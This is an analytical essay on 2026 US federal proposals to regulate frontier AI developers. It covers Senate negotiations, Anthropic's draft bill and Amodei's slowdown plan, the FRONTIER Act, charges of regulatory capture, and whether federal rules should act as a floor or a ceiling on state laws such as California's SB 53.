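The proposal with the most influential backers never became a bill. In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

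The proposal would have revived the central idea of SB 1047 and added testing by the government, which the California bill lacked. But the negotiators had not settled what would count as reasonable care, and they may not have agreed on the dangers either. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out the cyberattacks and losses of control that had alarmed the public that summer.

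Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had her own framework by early October. In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released another bipartisan outline on November 19.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) and its sequel, OpenAI asks for mandatory CAISI testing and independent assessments. Government testing would reduce the problem of companies choosing their own examiners, but CAISI could hardly do it well on its current budget.

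Anthropic drafted a bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

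Dario Amodei's plan of November 30 goes further in several ways. The October draft is mainly a way to stop an imminent catastrophe, while his plan would slow the work that might lead to one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. The government could block models it considered unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Baker Botts mentions no similar waiting period in the October draft.

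A developer that finished a model on March 1 could not use it to build a successor until April 30 under a 60-day wait, or May 30 under a 90-day wait. If each model helped to build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year under the shorter wait, or four under the longer one, however fast AI research became. Unlike California's proposed cap on computing power, this limit would not weaken as software improved, but it would have the same problem of defining AI research.

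Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing AI development is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A waiting period would only slow the improvement of models, so it would not prevent one that people could not control. Amodei argues that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

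Amodei calls the November plan an early outline. It leaves open details that a bill would have to settle, such as how courts would review a decision to block a model. Until Anthropic produces new legislative text, Congress cannot know how much of the plan the company would support in law.

### Whether Anthropic's draft was weaker

The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act. The draft is weaker on evaluators, who would only need to register. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the industry and that its methods are adequate before it gets a licence, which it could later lose.

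They were also right that Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act immediately, but under Anthropic's draft the secretary would first have to convince a judge. Courts can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, but the government would need to have its evidence ready. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the government had taken its main new product off the market in June without one. An official who wanted to punish a company could still misuse the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders.

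The objection is less convincing about the level of danger required, because both bills require an imminent risk of harm on a similar scale. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused harm on that scale. It is not clear that either bill would have let the government stop OpenAI's tests in July.

Anthropic's version may cover more companies. Its June framework, on which the draft builds, would apply to developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That would include a laboratory that spends that much but has no sales, which falls outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

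Both bills would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told The Next Web that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by making it too expensive for new rivals to compete. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules it proposes, so the suspicion is reasonable.

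Supporters of regulation reply that the duties would fall on Anthropic and its biggest competitors. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a press release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that the FRONTIER Act would cover only a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. The bill's thresholds support his claim, since a start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model would have no duties, and very few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years.

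A challenger that has just entered the middle tier has more reason to complain. If its revenue were $50 million over three years, a $5 million audit would take about 30 percent of its average annual revenue. But it would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would equal only 1.5 percent of that. The cost would be unwelcome but unlikely to keep a serious competitor out.

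The waiting period is also an odd way to protect a leading company, since Anthropic would have to stop using its best model for research while competitors worked to catch up. The rule could still benefit the leading companies as a group, because each could slow down without fearing that another would pull ahead. Letting them do so is the purpose of the rule, and the public might benefit too.

The charge is more persuasive about preemption. A large developer might accept a federal audit it can easily afford in return for protection from stricter state laws. It could then lobby one department in Washington to keep the federal requirements vague. Yet the Trump administration has itself spent a year trying to override state AI laws without offering binding federal duties in return.

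Regulatory capture is also possible without a statute. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and his September accord with the largest AI companies lets them choose their own auditors. With a statute, Congress would set the duties in public, and smaller companies could object before the bill became law.

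### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Under a federal maximum, often called a ceiling, states may not go beyond federal law. Under a federal minimum, or floor, they may add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets a maximum in the areas of disclosure, outside verification and incident reporting, with no expiry date. SB 53 shows the difference:

| Subject | SB 53 now | With a federal maximum | With a federal minimum |
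|---|---|---|---|
| Most incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but California could require 48 |
| Safety frameworks | No minimum standard | Federal minimum requirements | Federal requirements, and stricter state ones if California wants them |
| Outside audits | None | Every year | Every year, and California could add continuous checks |

On all of these points, even a federal maximum would require more of large developers than SB 53 does today. California would mainly lose the ability to go further, including by carrying out much of the plan it published in November. A maximum is risky when the technology changes this quickly, because states tend to act faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, made the same complaint about the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption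 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The bill would leave California some powers. It preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so the state could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. It also preserves state rules on children's safety and on the government's own use of AI. State attorneys general could receive federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, unless the federal government brought its own case. The bill does not list whistleblower protections or emergency shutdowns among the subjects it preempts, so California could argue that it can still regulate them.

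The bill's wording is also ambiguous. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". Its sponsors say it targets SB 53, but that law has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its obligations are not new.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules, because it does not delay preemption but gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If Trump signed it on March 1, 2027, California might have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework rules that day, while the federal ones would not apply until March 1, 2028. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence to the bill. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the replacements are ready (Capitol Releases).

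The industry's main argument for a maximum is consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one set of rules for all 50 states. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that a federal law must replace the state patchwork to help consumers and companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it shows little about the cost of three similar laws that apply to a few very large developers.

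Trahan's revised outline of November 19 would instead set a minimum. Lau and colleagues report that it would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

Under a federal minimum, somebody has to decide which law is stricter, and Broadband Breakfast asks who that would be. A state might require reports sooner than the federal law does, say within 48 hours, but cover fewer kinds of incident. A developer could then ask a court to throw out the whole state law because of its narrower scope. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring the laws to be compared one provision at a time. The state's deadline would then survive, and the federal list of incidents would apply.

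### The votes in the next Congress

Senate Democrats will still need four Republicans to reach the 60-vote threshold. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable, because Republicans such as Kennedy, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because even united Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

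Trump has given mixed signals about whether he would sign a bill. On September 14 he said the government already had the powers it needed. Nine days later Thune, who has said guardrails on frontier models make sense to him, told Axios that the president was "not really dug in" (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune was negotiating a bill at the time, so he had reason to sound hopeful.

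Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin expects wide support for making companies protect their model weights from theft, and sees signs of similar support for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. These measures could pass separately, without a deal on state law, or as part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him. Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding limits on chip exports to this year's version. Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the end of the year.

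A comprehensive law would probably need Trump's signature, and his administration has consistently asked for a single national standard. In June, Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. The election has since strengthened the Democrats' position. They might accept a federal ceiling on state rules for a few subjects and a fixed period if the federal duties were strong and already in force. But Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.
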